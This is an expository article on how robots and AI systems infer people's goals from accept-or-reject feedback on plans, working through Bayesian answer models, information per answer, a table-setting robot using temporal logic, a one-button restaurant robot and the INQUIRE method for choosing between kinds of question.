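# Learning people's goals from accept-or-reject feedback on plans, and how knowing about the learning changes the feedback

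## How a yes or no to a plan can reveal a goal

When a robot or other AI system learns from accept-or-reject feedback, it proposes a plan, a person says yes or no, and the system uses the answer to work out what the person wants and choose better plans later. This is part of preference learning, the area of AI research that infers people's wishes from their choices and reactions so that nobody has to write those wishes down in full, which people are bad at doing. Mechergui (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, gives the example of a household robot whose owner asks for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard, and makes a cup that meets the request but disappoints the owner. A "no" at that point would be useful if the robot could work out what the owner objected to.

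Yes-or-no answers are well suited to tasks that people can judge more easily than they can control. A robot arm with six joints needs six motor commands many times a second, which hardly anyone could supply by hand, but most people can watch a preview of a movement and say whether they like it. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (Paterson, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm that learns about its user only from answers of "satisfied" or "dissatisfied".

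People may know that the robot is learning from their answers, which complicates the inference. Someone who expects today's answer to change what the robot does next week has a reason to answer differently, and the robot then has to interpret a different kind of answer.

### One robot, eight drinks

For example, a household robot might make an afternoon drink for one person. The drink can be tea or coffee, with or without milk, and with or without sugar, which gives eight possibilities. The person wants exactly one of them, and the robot does not know which.

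The *goal* is what the person wants. Here it is a single target, but for other robots it may be a set of weights on several wishes, such as how much speed matters relative to tidiness. The robot cannot observe the goal and must infer it. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, such as boiling the water, filling a cup, adding milk and carrying the cup to the armchair. The person judges the sequence as a whole. Before any answer, the robot assigns each possible goal a probability, and these probabilities form the *prior*. With eight equally likely goals, each has a probability of 12.5%. After an answer, the robot updates these probabilities to the *posterior*, which becomes the prior for the next answer.

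Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, connects the two:

P(goal | accept) = P(accept | goal) × P(goal) / P(accept)

The vertical bar means "given". The denominator, P(accept), is the overall chance of a yes. To calculate it, the robot multiplies each goal's prior by the chance of a yes under that goal and adds up the results. For a reject, it replaces P(accept | goal) with 1 − P(accept | goal), and P(accept) with 1 − P(accept).

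Robots often infer people's goals in this way, according to a review by Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*. They consider it an advantage that the assumptions are explicit and easy to read, but warn that the results depend heavily on the assumed prior and the researcher's other modelling decisions.

The most important choice here is the *answer model*, P(accept | goal), which is the system's assumption about how likely a person with a given goal is to accept a given plan. The effect of a poor prior usually fades as answers accumulate, as long as the prior gave the true goal some probability. A wrong answer model is worse because it makes the system misread every new answer in the same way.

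### Two models of how people answer

In the simplest answer model, a person accepts a plan if it is good enough by their own goal and rejects it otherwise, except that with some fixed probability, say 10%, they give the opposite answer by mistake. The *acceptance threshold* is how good a plan must be to count as good enough.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies yes-or-no questions with errors of this sort. The update multiplies the probability of every goal that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and the probability of every other goal by 0.1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Nowak assumes that errors are independent, so asking the same question again gives a fresh chance of a correct answer. That assumption probably doesn't hold for people, because someone who misread the preview of a plan may well misread it again.

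A fixed error rate also treats all mistakes alike. A person is as likely to accept a terrible plan by accident as one that falls just short. The logistic model drops this assumption and lets the chance of a yes rise smoothly with the value of the plan:

P(accept | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (V − τ)))

V is the plan's value under the goal, τ is the acceptance threshold, and κ sets how steep the curve is. At the threshold, the chance of a yes is one half. If κ is about 2.2, a plan one point above the threshold gets a yes 90% of the time, and a plan two points above gets one nearly 99% of the time. Errors are therefore most common for plans near the threshold. As κ grows without limit, the curve becomes a step and the errors disappear.

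Where does the threshold come from? Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one derivation. They model people as choosing among options with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. They then point to experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. So a reward stands for the robot's own plan, and a punishment stands for the plan the person had expected. With only these two options the formula becomes

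P(reward) = exp(β × r(plan)) / (exp(β × r(plan)) + exp(β × r(expected)))

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives the logistic curve again, with β as the steepness and the value of the *expected* plan as the threshold. If this model is right, the threshold can move as the person's expectations change. After a month of excellent tea, a person may reject a cup they would have accepted in the first week.

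Other researchers use the same curve but put the threshold elsewhere. In the simulation by Paterson and colleagues, the user compares the previewed plan with the average of all the plans the robot is currently considering, so the user accepts a mediocre plan if the alternatives are bad. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) make the threshold rise with the distance between the proposal and the current state, on the grounds that big changes are harder to check. The steepness of the curve is also a modelling choice. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) infer preferences from observed actions. They give the steepness its own prior and estimate it together with the preferences.

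### How much one answer can tell

The information in an answer is measured in *bits*. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so narrowing eight drinks to one takes three bits. A yes or no supplies at most one bit on average, and usually less.

How much less depends on the plan. The expected information is

H(P(accept)) − the average, over goals, of H(P(accept | goal))

where H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p). The function H measures how uncertain a yes-or-no answer is. It equals 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certainty. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the part of that uncertainty which would remain even if the robot knew the goal, because people slip.

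Suppose first that the person never answers by mistake, so the second term is zero. If the robot brings a cup of tea with a milk jug and a sugar bowl beside it, the plan suits all four goals that involve tea. The chance of a yes is one half, and the expected information from the answer is H(0.5) = 1 bit. If the robot brings tea with the milk already in and no sugar, the plan suits only one goal. The chance of a yes is then one in eight, and the expected information is H(0.125) = 0.54 bits.

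If the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, every answer contains H(0.1) = 0.47 bits of noise, which must be subtracted from the total. The information from the four-goal plan drops to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For the one-goal plan, the chance of a yes rises to 1/8 × 0.9 + 7/8 × 0.1 = 0.2, since some of the yeses are mistakes. H(0.2) is 0.72, and subtracting the noise leaves 0.25 bits.

| Plan | Goals it suits | Bits without errors | Bits with 10% errors |
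|---|---|---|---|
| Milky tea, no sugar | 1 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Milky tea, sugar bowl beside it | 2 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Tea, milk jug and sugar bowl beside it | 4 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Pots of tea and coffee, milk jug and sugar bowl | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The best question is the one that splits the remaining goals most evenly, a rule Nowak analyses. Identifying one of N possibilities takes at least log₂ N answers. Under certain conditions on the available questions, the even-split rule needs at most a constant multiple of that number, and so does a version that handles wrong answers by reweighting the possibilities after each answer. For the drinks, three well-chosen plans are enough if the person makes no mistakes. If 10% of the answers are wrong, collecting three bits takes about six answers on average, and some doubt always remains. An even split may not exist, because one plan can't always suit several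 goals. For example, a robot can put the sugar in a bowl on the side, but it can't load a dishwasher in two ways at once.

### What a yes tells and what a no tells

The 0.25 bits for the milky, unsweetened tea is an average of 0.78 bits for a yes and 0.12 bits for a no, weighted by the no being four times as likely. If the person accepts, the probability of that goal rises from 12.5% to 0.1125 / 0.2 = 56%, and each of the other seven falls to about 6%. If the person rejects, the probability of that goal falls to 0.0125 / 0.8 = 1.6%, and each of the others rises from 12.5% to only 14%. The robot can then nearly rule out one drink, but it has learned almost nothing about the remaining seven.

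The rarer answer is the more informative one, whether it is an acceptance or a rejection. If a tray offers every drink except coffee with milk and sugar, most people will accept it, so the robot learns very little from a yes. A no raises the probability that the person wants the missing drink to 56%. A robot that knows nothing yet will mostly propose plans that suit few of the possible goals, so it learns more from an acceptance than from one of the many rejections. Once it proposes mostly good plans, rejections become the rarer and more informative answer.

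In the limiting case, the robot offers the tray with both pots, milk and sugar, which suits everyone, and learns nothing about the person's goal. The person accepts this tray 90% of the time whatever the goal is, so Bayes' rule multiplies all eight probabilities by the same number and the posterior equals the prior.

A system that proposes only what seems most likely to please the user may not learn the user's goal, and Zhu and colleagues built a small test of this. A simulated user prefers one of two final states, and the assistant gets two proposals. The preferred state is worth 5 to the user and the other is worth 4, so proposing either one at once is fairly safe but reveals little. The assistant can instead start with an intermediate step towards one of them, worth 1 if it leads the right way and −3 if it leads the wrong way. A user is likely to accept the right step and reject the wrong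 one. A planner that started with an intermediate step reached the preferred state in 81.5% of 200 runs. A planner that always chose the best immediate result reached it in 55%, little better than guessing. Looking two moves ahead did not help by itself, since a planner that did so but ignored how the first answer would change its probabilities reached the preferred state in only 55.5%.

These users were programs that followed the logistic model, and the task was designed to reward probing, so we can't infer much about real assistants from the size of the gap. The logic still seems sound. Zhu and colleagues also prove a related result about a different unknown, which is how strongly a user's acceptance threshold rises with the size of a proposed change. Under their assumptions, the most informative proposal for learning this is always one that the user will probably reject. In their example,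 a yes becomes less likely than a no once the change exceeds 2 units, and the most informative change is about 3 units, where the chance of a yes is around 17%.

Another weakness of rejections is that they come without reasons. When the person turns down the milky, unsweetened tea, they may object to the tea, the milk or the missing sugar. So the robot lowers its probability that the person wants tea from 50% to 44%, and lowers the probabilities for milk and for no sugar by the same amount. An acceptance would have raised all three to 75%.

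Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, describe the same problem for choices between two plans. Their robot shows a user one plan in which it closes the kitchen cupboards and serves snacks before setting out dishes, and another in which it does neither. If the user picks the first, the choice doesn't show whether they cared about the cupboards, the snacks or both. They regard this ambiguity as unavoidable, because testing one preference at a time would take too many questions. Accept-or-reject answers add another possibility, raised by Zhu and colleagues, that a person may reject an acceptable plan because they are unwilling to check it. A correction would show the person's reason, but would take them more work.

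Paterson and colleagues had mixed results when they tested whether a simulated robot arm could infer a user's goal from yes-or-no answers. Four objects lay in front of the arm, and the user secretly wanted it to touch two of them at the same time. This made six equally likely goals, or 2.6 bits of uncertainty. Before each short movement, the robot previewed the plan with the highest expected information and used Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the goal from the user's answer. It succeeded in 73.4% of 576 trials, compared with 97.9% when the researchers gave it the goal.

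The robot had still mostly not found out what the user wanted, even though the user answered exactly as the robot assumed. Its final best guess was right in between 17% and 47% of trials, depending on the number of links in the arm, and random guessing would be right in 17%. With six links, it still had about 2.4 of the original 2.6 bits of uncertainty, yet it succeeded in 78% of trials. Touching the wrong objects carried no penalty, so an arm could presumably satisfy the user by touching most of them. Success at the task is therefore poor evidence that a system has inferred the goal.

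### When the answer model is wrong

In the drinks example, suppose the robot proposes milky tea without sugar one day and sweet tea without milk on a later day, and the person accepts both. What does the person want?

If the robot assumes a strict person, who accepts only the exact drink, one of the two answers must have been a slip, and the goal is very likely one of the two drinks it proposed. If it assumes an easy-going person, who accepts any drink with at least two of the three features right, neither answer has to be a slip. Two drinks the robot had not proposed, milky tea with sugar and tea with nothing in it, each differ from both proposals by only one feature. With the same prior and the same 10% error rate, Bayes' rule gives the following.

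| Goal | If the person is strict | If the person is easy-going |
|---|---|---|
| Milky tea, no sugar (proposed) | 37.5% | 4.5% |
| Sweet tea, no milk (proposed) | 37.5% | 4.5% |
| Milky tea with sugar | 4.2% | 40.5% |
| Plain tea | 4.2% | 40.5% |
| All four coffees together | 16.7% | 10.0% |

Moving the acceptance threshold reverses the conclusion, and the robot cannot tell from the two answers which column to use. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the general danger that a robot that adapts using a wrong model of the person may end up with a worse objective than one a designer had written by hand.

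A robot could try to estimate the threshold along with the goal, as Zhu and colleagues do. This works best if the person keeps answering in the same way. But people adapt to the robots around them, and Hoffman and colleagues remark that this makes any inference about them quickly become outdated. People may also adapt to the learning itself. *Awareness of learning*, the person's knowledge that the system will use their answers to change its later behaviour, may change which answer model is correct.

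People giving literal feedback judge only the plan they are shown, saying yes if it is good enough and no if it is not. When they give teaching feedback, which the literature calls pedagogic, they choose their answer for what the system will learn from it.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows how much a robot's conclusions can depend on whether it assumes a person is literal or teaching. The example uses a demonstration instead of a yes or no. A robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass, so it watches a person take a walk, and the person stays on the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person picks each route half the time, so the walk is weak evidence and lowers the chance that grass is allowed from one in two to one in three. A teaching person would have deliberately stepped on the grass if it were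 allowed, so a robot that assumes teaching concludes from the same walk that it isn't.

Suppose an easy-going person wants milky tea with sugar, and a robot offers milky tea without sugar. If the person answers literally, they accept, because two of the three features (tea, milk and sugar) are right. But a person who knows that the robot is learning might expect a yes to mean unsweetened tea every day, and say no in order to get the sugar. A robot that still assumes the person is easy-going and literal takes the no as a sign that at least two features were wrong. It raises its probability for coffee from 50% to 70% and lowers its probability for milky tea with sugar, the drink the person wanted, from 12.5% to 2.5%.

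## A table-setting robot that learns from "acceptable" and "not acceptable"

In the drinks example, the robot only had to learn what belonged in the cup. Many household tasks also have rules about order. Someone setting a table may want the dinner plate down before the bowl that stands on it, and no fork if dinner is soup. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, describe a robot that learns rules like these. A teacher demonstrates the task twice. The robot then sets the table, and the teacher says whether the result was acceptable.

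### Goals that depend on the order of events

Shah and colleagues write each goal as a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating how things must behave over time. One of their formulas for a table is

G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate)

G means "always", F means "at some point", U means "until", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". So the formula means that the fork never goes on the table, the bowl goes on at some point, and the bowl stays off until the plate is on. Every goal the robot considers combines clauses of these three types.

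A plan either satisfies the whole formula or fails it, so in the answer model the teacher accepts every plan that satisfies the formula and rejects all others. The robot doesn't have to estimate an acceptance threshold, but it also can't represent a teacher who prefers a table with a fork but will accept one without. If that teacher labels a table without a fork "acceptable", the robot concludes that forks are optional.

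Most methods for teaching robots score each step using only the current state of the world. Researchers call such scores Markov, hence the "non-Markov" in the study's title. These scores don't work here because a table with a plate and a bowl on it looks the same whichever went down first. Shah and Shah (2020) point out in *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks*, a short forerunner of the study, that you need the whole history to tell whether the robot followed the rule.

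The robot therefore needs a memory. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, by Shah, Li and Shah (2019), the robot keeps track of the part of each candidate formula that it still has to satisfy. Once the plate is down, the formula above shrinks to "no fork, and the bowl at some point". If the bowl goes down first, the formula fails permanently. The robot gets a score only at the end. Each formula adds its probability to the score if the robot satisfied it and subtracts its probability if not, so a table that has probability p of being acceptable scores 2p − 1. When no teacher is around, the robot sets the table in the way that scores highest.

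### From two demonstrations to a question

The robot starts with a prior over formulas, which a program generates at random in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), the paper that sets out the inference method. The program includes each possible "always" or "at some point" clause with probability 80%. In one version, it then shuffles the objects and cuts the list into chains, and the robot must follow the order within each chain. With five objects, there are 32 ways to choose which are compulsory and 501 ways to sort them into chains, or about 16,000 combinations before any "never" clauses. The program estimates the posterior from a random sample of formulas.

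Demonstrations shift the prior toward strict rules. Each clause in a formula can be true or false, so a formula with N clauses has 2^N possible outcomes, only one of which satisfies every clause. A demonstration is very unlikely to satisfy a long formula by chance, so Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a satisfied formula by 2^N. It multiplies the probability of a violated formula by a tiny factor.

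To find a useful question, the robot then works out how likely each possible way of setting the table is to be acceptable, and carries out the one whose probability is closest to 50% in front of the teacher. This strategy is called uncertainty sampling. With a teacher who never makes mistakes, it amounts to the even split that worked best for the drinks.

If the teacher says "acceptable", the robot updates as it would after a demonstration. After "not acceptable", it applies the tiny factor to formulas that the table satisfies and 2^N / (2^N − 1) to the others, where N is the number of clauses. The second factor is 2 for one clause, 4/3 for two and 8/7 for three, so a rejection slightly favours simpler formulas.

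### A small example

Suppose the robot has four candidate rules, all equally likely at first. All four make the bowl compulsory, but they differ in whether the fork is also compulsory and whether the plate must go down before the bowl. The teacher puts out plate, bowl and fork, in that order, twice. Both demonstrations satisfy all four rules. The factors for each demonstration are 2, 4, 4 and 8, so the factors for the pair are 4, 16, 16 and 64, which add up to 100.

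| Rule | Prior | After two demonstrations | After "acceptable" with no fork | After "not acceptable" with no fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 25% | 4% | 11% | 0% |
| Bowl, plate before it | 25% | 16% | 89% | 0% |
| Bowl and fork | 25% | 16% | 0% | 23% |
| Bowl and fork, plate before bowl | 25% | 64% | 0% | 77% |

If the robot copies the demonstration, it satisfies every rule and learns nothing, like the robot that brought a tray with every drink. It can instead put out the plate and the bowl without the fork, which has a 20% chance of being acceptable. Putting out all three items, but the bowl before the plate, also has a 20% chance, and putting out only the bowl has a 4% chance. The first two plans are equally close to 50%, so suppose the robot leaves out the fork. The last two columns show what it concludes from each verdict, with the tiny factors rounded to zero. If the teacher accepts,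 the robot rules out the rule it had considered most likely. It can then put the bowl down without a plate, and if the teacher rejects that, only one rule is left.

The extra probability this update gives to strict rules is hard to justify, because the robot chose to leave out the fork and would have done so whichever rule was true. Favoring strict rules makes sense when the teacher chooses what to show, since a teacher who wanted only a bowl would have had no reason to put the plate down first. Here, the verdict should only remove the rules it contradicts. The two remaining rules would keep their old ratio of 4 to 16, which gives 20% and 80% instead of 11% and 89%. The difference is small here, but every further "acceptable" would widen it.

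### Simulated teachers

Shah and colleagues first tested the method in simulation. The robot had to visit up to five places and avoid up to five threats, following a hidden formula that the researchers drew at random for each run. It always started with two correct demonstrations. In the *Active* condition, it then asked for verdicts on the executions it was most uncertain about. In *Random*, it asked about executions made up of random actions. In *Batch*, it asked nothing and received enough extra demonstrations to match the total number of executions in the other conditions. The researchers did 200 runs for each number of questions from one to six.

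They measured how uncertain the robot still was and how close its beliefs were to the truth. For closeness, they took the number of clauses a candidate formula shared with the true one, divided it by the number of distinct clauses in the two formulas combined, and averaged the result over the posterior. A score of 1 means the robot has found the true formula and is sure of it.

*Active* had the highest median similarity, and its lead grew with the number of executions. *Random* reduced the robot's uncertainty more slowly than the other two. The *Batch* robot ended up about as confident as the *Active* one but was more often wrong. Shah and colleagues suspect that repeated demonstrations caused this, and the example above shows how they could. If the teacher sets the table the same way twice more, the probability that the fork is compulsory and the plate must come first rises from 64% to 89%,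 even if the teacher doesn't care about forks. Shah, Kamath and colleagues found something similar with 71 real demonstrations of table setting from six people. Under one of the two priors they tried, the most probable formula required the fork to go down before the spoon. Nobody had asked for that, but the order was different in only four of the 71 demonstrations.

In a research statement, *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices*, Shah reports a larger contrast, also from simulation. The active robot was nearly certain of the true formula after eight executions, while a robot that saw only demonstrations struggled to match it after 50. These figures probably overstate the active robot's advantage over a robot that learns from human demonstrations. The robot in the example would have learned just as much from a demonstration without a fork as it did from the verdict, and a thoughtful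 teacher might well give one. Shah also reports that people were better than the simulated teacher at training a robot by demonstration alone, and takes this as a sign that people do a task differently when they are teaching it.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, tested a learner that asks only about executions on which its current best formula and some rival disagree. A simulated teacher labelled them without errors. On 20 abstract target formulas, the learner found the right one every time. It needed 16.2 labels on average when it took the rivals in order of size, including ten labels on random executions at the start. When it instead preferred the executions that split the remaining formulas most evenly, it needed 15.7. So much of the gain over random questions may come from not asking about executions that every plausible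 rule judges alike.

### People teaching the robot

The user study had 27 participants, not counting three whose sessions ended when the robot broke down. Fifteen came to the laboratory. The other 12 took part by video call because of the pandemic and gave their demonstrations by commanding the robot remotely. Each person gave two demonstrations and three verdicts, and then watched the robot set the table three times as a test.

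In the first task, the robot had to put all five objects on the table. The dinner plate had to go first, then the small plate, then the bowl, while the knife and fork could go at any point. The second task required only the dinner plate and then the bowl. The knife and fork were optional, and the small plate had to stay off the table. Twenty-one people taught the first task and six taught the second.

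The robot set the table correctly in every test, but its beliefs about the goal were less accurate. Their median similarity to the true formula was 0.83. The robot's most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 people who taught the first task and two of the six who taught the second, which leaves 11 of the 27 for whom it was wrong. The simulated arm of Paterson and colleagues also often succeeded without identifying its user's goal. If a robot wrongly infers that the fork is compulsory, the error will show only when the fork is missing. Shah and Shah mention a missing object as something an owner might worry about.

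The study also doesn't show how much the verdicts contributed. Three yes-or-no answers supply at most three bits, and picking one of 16,000 equally likely formulas takes about 14, so the demonstrations and the prior must have supplied most of the information. A group that gave five demonstrations and no verdicts would have helped to show what the verdicts added, but the user study had no such group.

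The method assumes that the teacher's verdicts are always right. Suppose the teacher in the small example doesn't mind whether there is a fork but rejects the table without one by mistake. The probabilities of both rules that make the fork optional drop to almost zero. The robot is now unsure only whether the plate must come first, so it asks about that next. Once the teacher answers correctly, the robot is nearly certain that it must always put out a fork.

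### Judging a plan before or after the robot carries it out

Participants gave their verdict only after the robot had finished. To find out whether the plate matters, the robot therefore has to set a table without it, even though the teacher may well object. This does little harm in a laboratory, but it would be a bad way to find out whether a pan may go on the stove before the oil is in it.

Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, avoid this by asking their questions on a screen. In their program, LtlTalk, a user types a command such as "take one red item" and steers a simulated robot through it once. The program then generates scenes to distinguish between the command's possible meanings. In one scene, the robot takes a green item and the user rejects this. In another, the robot takes one of two red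 items and the user accepts, which leaves only one possible meaning. Most tasks needed fewer than four such judgments. A generated scene can contain any objects the question requires, including ones a real kitchen may lack.

The table-setting study can't show whether knowing about the learning changes people's feedback, because all the participants knew they were teaching. The researchers had also told them which table arrangement to teach, so they had little reason to adjust their verdicts to steer the robot. People with their own opinions about how to set a table might behave differently. Shah later extended the method in a thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, so that the robot could also decide whether to ask for a verdict or another demonstration.

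### A restaurant robot with one button

A more recent robot needs even less feedback. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot with an arm took orders and served customers in a mock restaurant. A language model chose each action from a list of skills, and customers could press a single button on a tablet if something went wrong. When a customer pressed it, the language model received the order and the list of actions so far, guessed what had failed, and made a new plan.

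Without the button, the robot served 21 of 38 orders correctly, or 55%. With it, the robot served 43 of 50, or 86%. The button explains only part of the difference. Customers pressed it during eight orders, and the robot recovered in all eight. Without those recoveries it would have served 35 of 50, or 70%, which is still above 55%. The two conditions had different participants, and with so few orders the remaining gap could be chance. Customers who had the button also reported less anxiety about the robot, averaging 2.2 on a five-point scale against 3.1 for those without it. Since few of them pressed it, Terashima and colleagues suggest that just having a way to intervene was reassuring.

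A press signals that something failed, but not what. The robot may have misheard the order, picked up the wrong drink or gone to the wrong place, and the signal is the same at every stage. The language model has to infer the cause, and if the robot misheard the order, the record the model works from contains the mistake. The table-setting robot also gets only a "no", but it keeps a probability for each explanation and can design its next attempt to distinguish between them. Terashima and colleagues don't describe a method like this, or any step that would save what the robot learned from a press for the next customer.

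Some customers also didn't notice when the robot failed, and others, especially children, noticed but didn't press the button. Seven of the 42 orders without a button press had failed, so a robot that treated no press as approval would have been wrong for one in six of them.

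## A robot that chooses between yes-or-no questions and richer ones

When a user rejected a plan, the table-setting robot and the restaurant robot received only a "no". A robot can also ask for other kinds of answer. If it doesn't know where its user wants the mushrooms on a pizza, it can place one and ask whether that is acceptable. It can also show two placements and ask which is better, ask the user to move a mushroom it has already placed, or ask the user to place one. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses between these four kinds of question. Before asking, the system estimates how much it would learn about the user's goal from each answer, and it can weigh that against the effort of answering.

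### Feedback as a choice from a set

To compare a demonstration with a yes, the robot needs a common scale. Jeon and colleagues provide one with *reward-rational choice*, which treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Their model of reward and punishment is the case with only two options. In general, the chance that a person picks option c from the set C is

P(c | goal, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

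The sum is over every option c′ in C. A goal assigns values to plans, not to button presses or pushes, so the function ψ, called the grounding, first turns each option into a plan. The value of that plan is r, and β is again the person's reliability.

A choice is informative only about the options the person passed over, so the robot has to know what the set was.

| Feedback | Options | What the choice shows, if the person makes no mistakes |
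|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every plan the person could have shown | This plan is at least as good as any other |
| Pairwise choice | The two plans on offer | The chosen plan is at least as good as the other one |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made | This change is at least as good as any other change |
| Emergency stop | Stopping the robot or letting it go on | Standing still is at least as good as going on |
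| Accept or reject | This plan or an unstated alternative | Depends on the alternative |

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how far different kinds of feedback narrow down a goal. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most possible goals and emergency stops ruled out the fewest. With unlimited feedback, pairwise choices ruled out the most, and emergency stops still ruled out the fewest.

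A pairwise choice can compare any two plans, while a stop always compares a plan with standing still partway through it. However many stops the robot observes, it never sees the person choose between two finished plans. The number of possible answers can't explain the gap, because a pairwise choice and a stop both have two.

### The missing alternative

When someone rejects a plan, the robot sees what they turned down but not what they would have preferred. The robot may not know the expected plan that Jeon and colleagues use as the alternative. INQUIRE compares the plan with the other plans the robot could have carried out:

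P(accept | goal) = exp(β × r(plan)) / (exp(β × r(plan)) + average of exp(β × r(other plan)))

The exponential gives the best plans most of the weight in this average, so the formula describes a demanding person. Suppose there are 100 plans with values evenly spaced from 0.01 to 1, and β is 20, as in INQUIRE. A plan worth about 0.85 then has a 50% chance of a yes, and a plan worth 0.75 has only an 11% chance.

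The simulated teacher in the INQUIRE experiments was more lenient. Callaghan (2023) reports in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, a thesis covering INQUIRE and a follow-up study, that this teacher accepted any plan in the top quarter. It would therefore always have accepted the plan worth 0.75.

The mismatch grows when the robot learns from the answer. In INQUIRE's update formula, a yes counts exactly as much as a demonstration of the same plan, as if the teacher had picked it out of all 100. The robot therefore treats "good enough" as "best", the same mistake as assuming a person is strict when they are easy-going. A no has little effect because it only suggests that the plan wasn't the best of the 100, which was already likely.

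Callaghan uses another answer model in the follow-up study, with no alternative plan at all:

P(accept | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β × r(plan)))

The acceptance threshold here is a value of zero, but in two of Callaghan's three ways of representing goals, every plan has a positive value. With β at 20, even a plan worth 0.1 should get a yes 98% of the time. A robot using this model would therefore calculate that yes-or-no questions provide almost no information.

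### Information per unit of effort

INQUIRE represents the goal as a set of weights on features of a plan, such as a topping's position and its distance from the nearest other topping. It keeps a sample of possible weights and generates random plans from its current state. For each kind of question, it searches for the one with the highest expected information, calculated in the same way as for the drinks. Then it compares the four winners by

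score = expected information / log(cost)

Fitzgerald and colleagues set the cost at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a pairwise choice and 5 for a yes-or-no verdict. They offer these numbers as an example and expect the right costs to differ between tasks.

Dividing by the logarithm of the cost, instead of the cost itself, weakens the robot's preference for low-cost questions. A verdict has a cost of 5 and a demonstration has a cost of 20, but log 5 is 54% of log 20. The robot therefore prefers the verdict only if it expects at least 54% as much information from it. Against a pairwise choice, the threshold is 70%. If the robot divided by the cost itself, the thresholds would be 25% and 50%.

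Taking the logarithm also makes the answer depend on the unit of effort. If the researchers had used smaller units and written the costs as 200, 150, 100 and 50, a verdict would have needed 74% as much information as a demonstration, with no change in anyone's workload. Some exchange rate between information and effort is unavoidable, and it is probably better to state it openly. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) tests one method that does this with an explicit scale factor on the cost.

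### When the robot asked for a verdict

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated tasks. The robot had to estimate eight hidden numbers, steer a simple mechanical system, land a spacecraft, and place toppings evenly on the left half of a pizza. It asked 20 questions per run, either from a new starting state each time or always from the same one. The teachers were programs, so the experiments are evidence about how much a robot can learn from a yes or no, but not about how people react to a robot learning from them. In the pizza task, a "plan" was only the position of the next topping.

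When the robot ignored costs, it never asked for verdicts on any task. On three tasks it asked for one demonstration and then switched to pairwise choices, though it sometimes went back to demonstrations when landing the spacecraft. The researchers didn't allow demonstrations on the number-estimation task because one would have given away the answer. On that task, the robot asked for corrections in its first 14 to 18 questions and pairwise choices after that. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar order in a simulated grid world, where demonstrations were best early and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

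A verdict and a pairwise choice can each supply at most one bit. The robot asks for no verdicts because it picks both plans in a pairwise choice, so it can make them differ in exactly the respect it is unsure about. For a verdict it picks only one plan, and the answer also depends on the person's threshold for accepting a plan.

Once the robot took into account the burden of each question, it asked for more verdicts. These were worth asking for only because the researchers had set their burden low. The robot asked for them at the start when steering the mechanical system, in the middle when estimating numbers, and throughout when landing the spacecraft.

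INQUIRE learned better on average than robots restricted to one kind of question. It also beat DemPref, an earlier method that always asks for three demonstrations followed by pairwise choices. INQUIRE's advantage was clearest when every question started from the same state, since a second demonstration from the same state tends to look like the first. When the effort each question took was counted, INQUIRE also had the best average accuracy relative to that effort.

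These simulated teachers never made mistakes. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a mistaken yes or no may convey the opposite of what the person meant, while a flawed demonstration may still complete the task. INQUIRE nevertheless used the same β for all four kinds of answer. With real people, yes-or-no answers would probably do worse than these results suggest.

In the follow-up study, Callaghan also tested robots that used only one kind of question. The table below gives scores after 20 questions on a pizza task with six features, when the robot represented the goal in the same way as its simulated teacher. A higher score means the robot's pizza was closer to the teacher's ideal.

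| What the goal consists of | Demonstrations | Pairwise choices | Corrections | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on features | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.432 | 0.186 |
| Weights on low, middle and high values of each feature | 0.999 | 0.695 | 0.355 | 0.285 |
| Weights and a preferred value for each feature | 0.998 | 0.839 | 0.720 | 0.591 |

Verdicts came last in all three rows, and in seven of the nine combinations of robot and teacher that Callaghan tried. This may be partly because the robot's answer model assumed a fixed threshold of zero, while the teacher set its threshold halfway between the best and worst results it expected and moved it as it watched the robot's attempts. The comparison also gave each kind of feedback 20 questions regardless of effort. By INQUIRE's measure of effort, the demonstrations took four times as much work as the verdicts.

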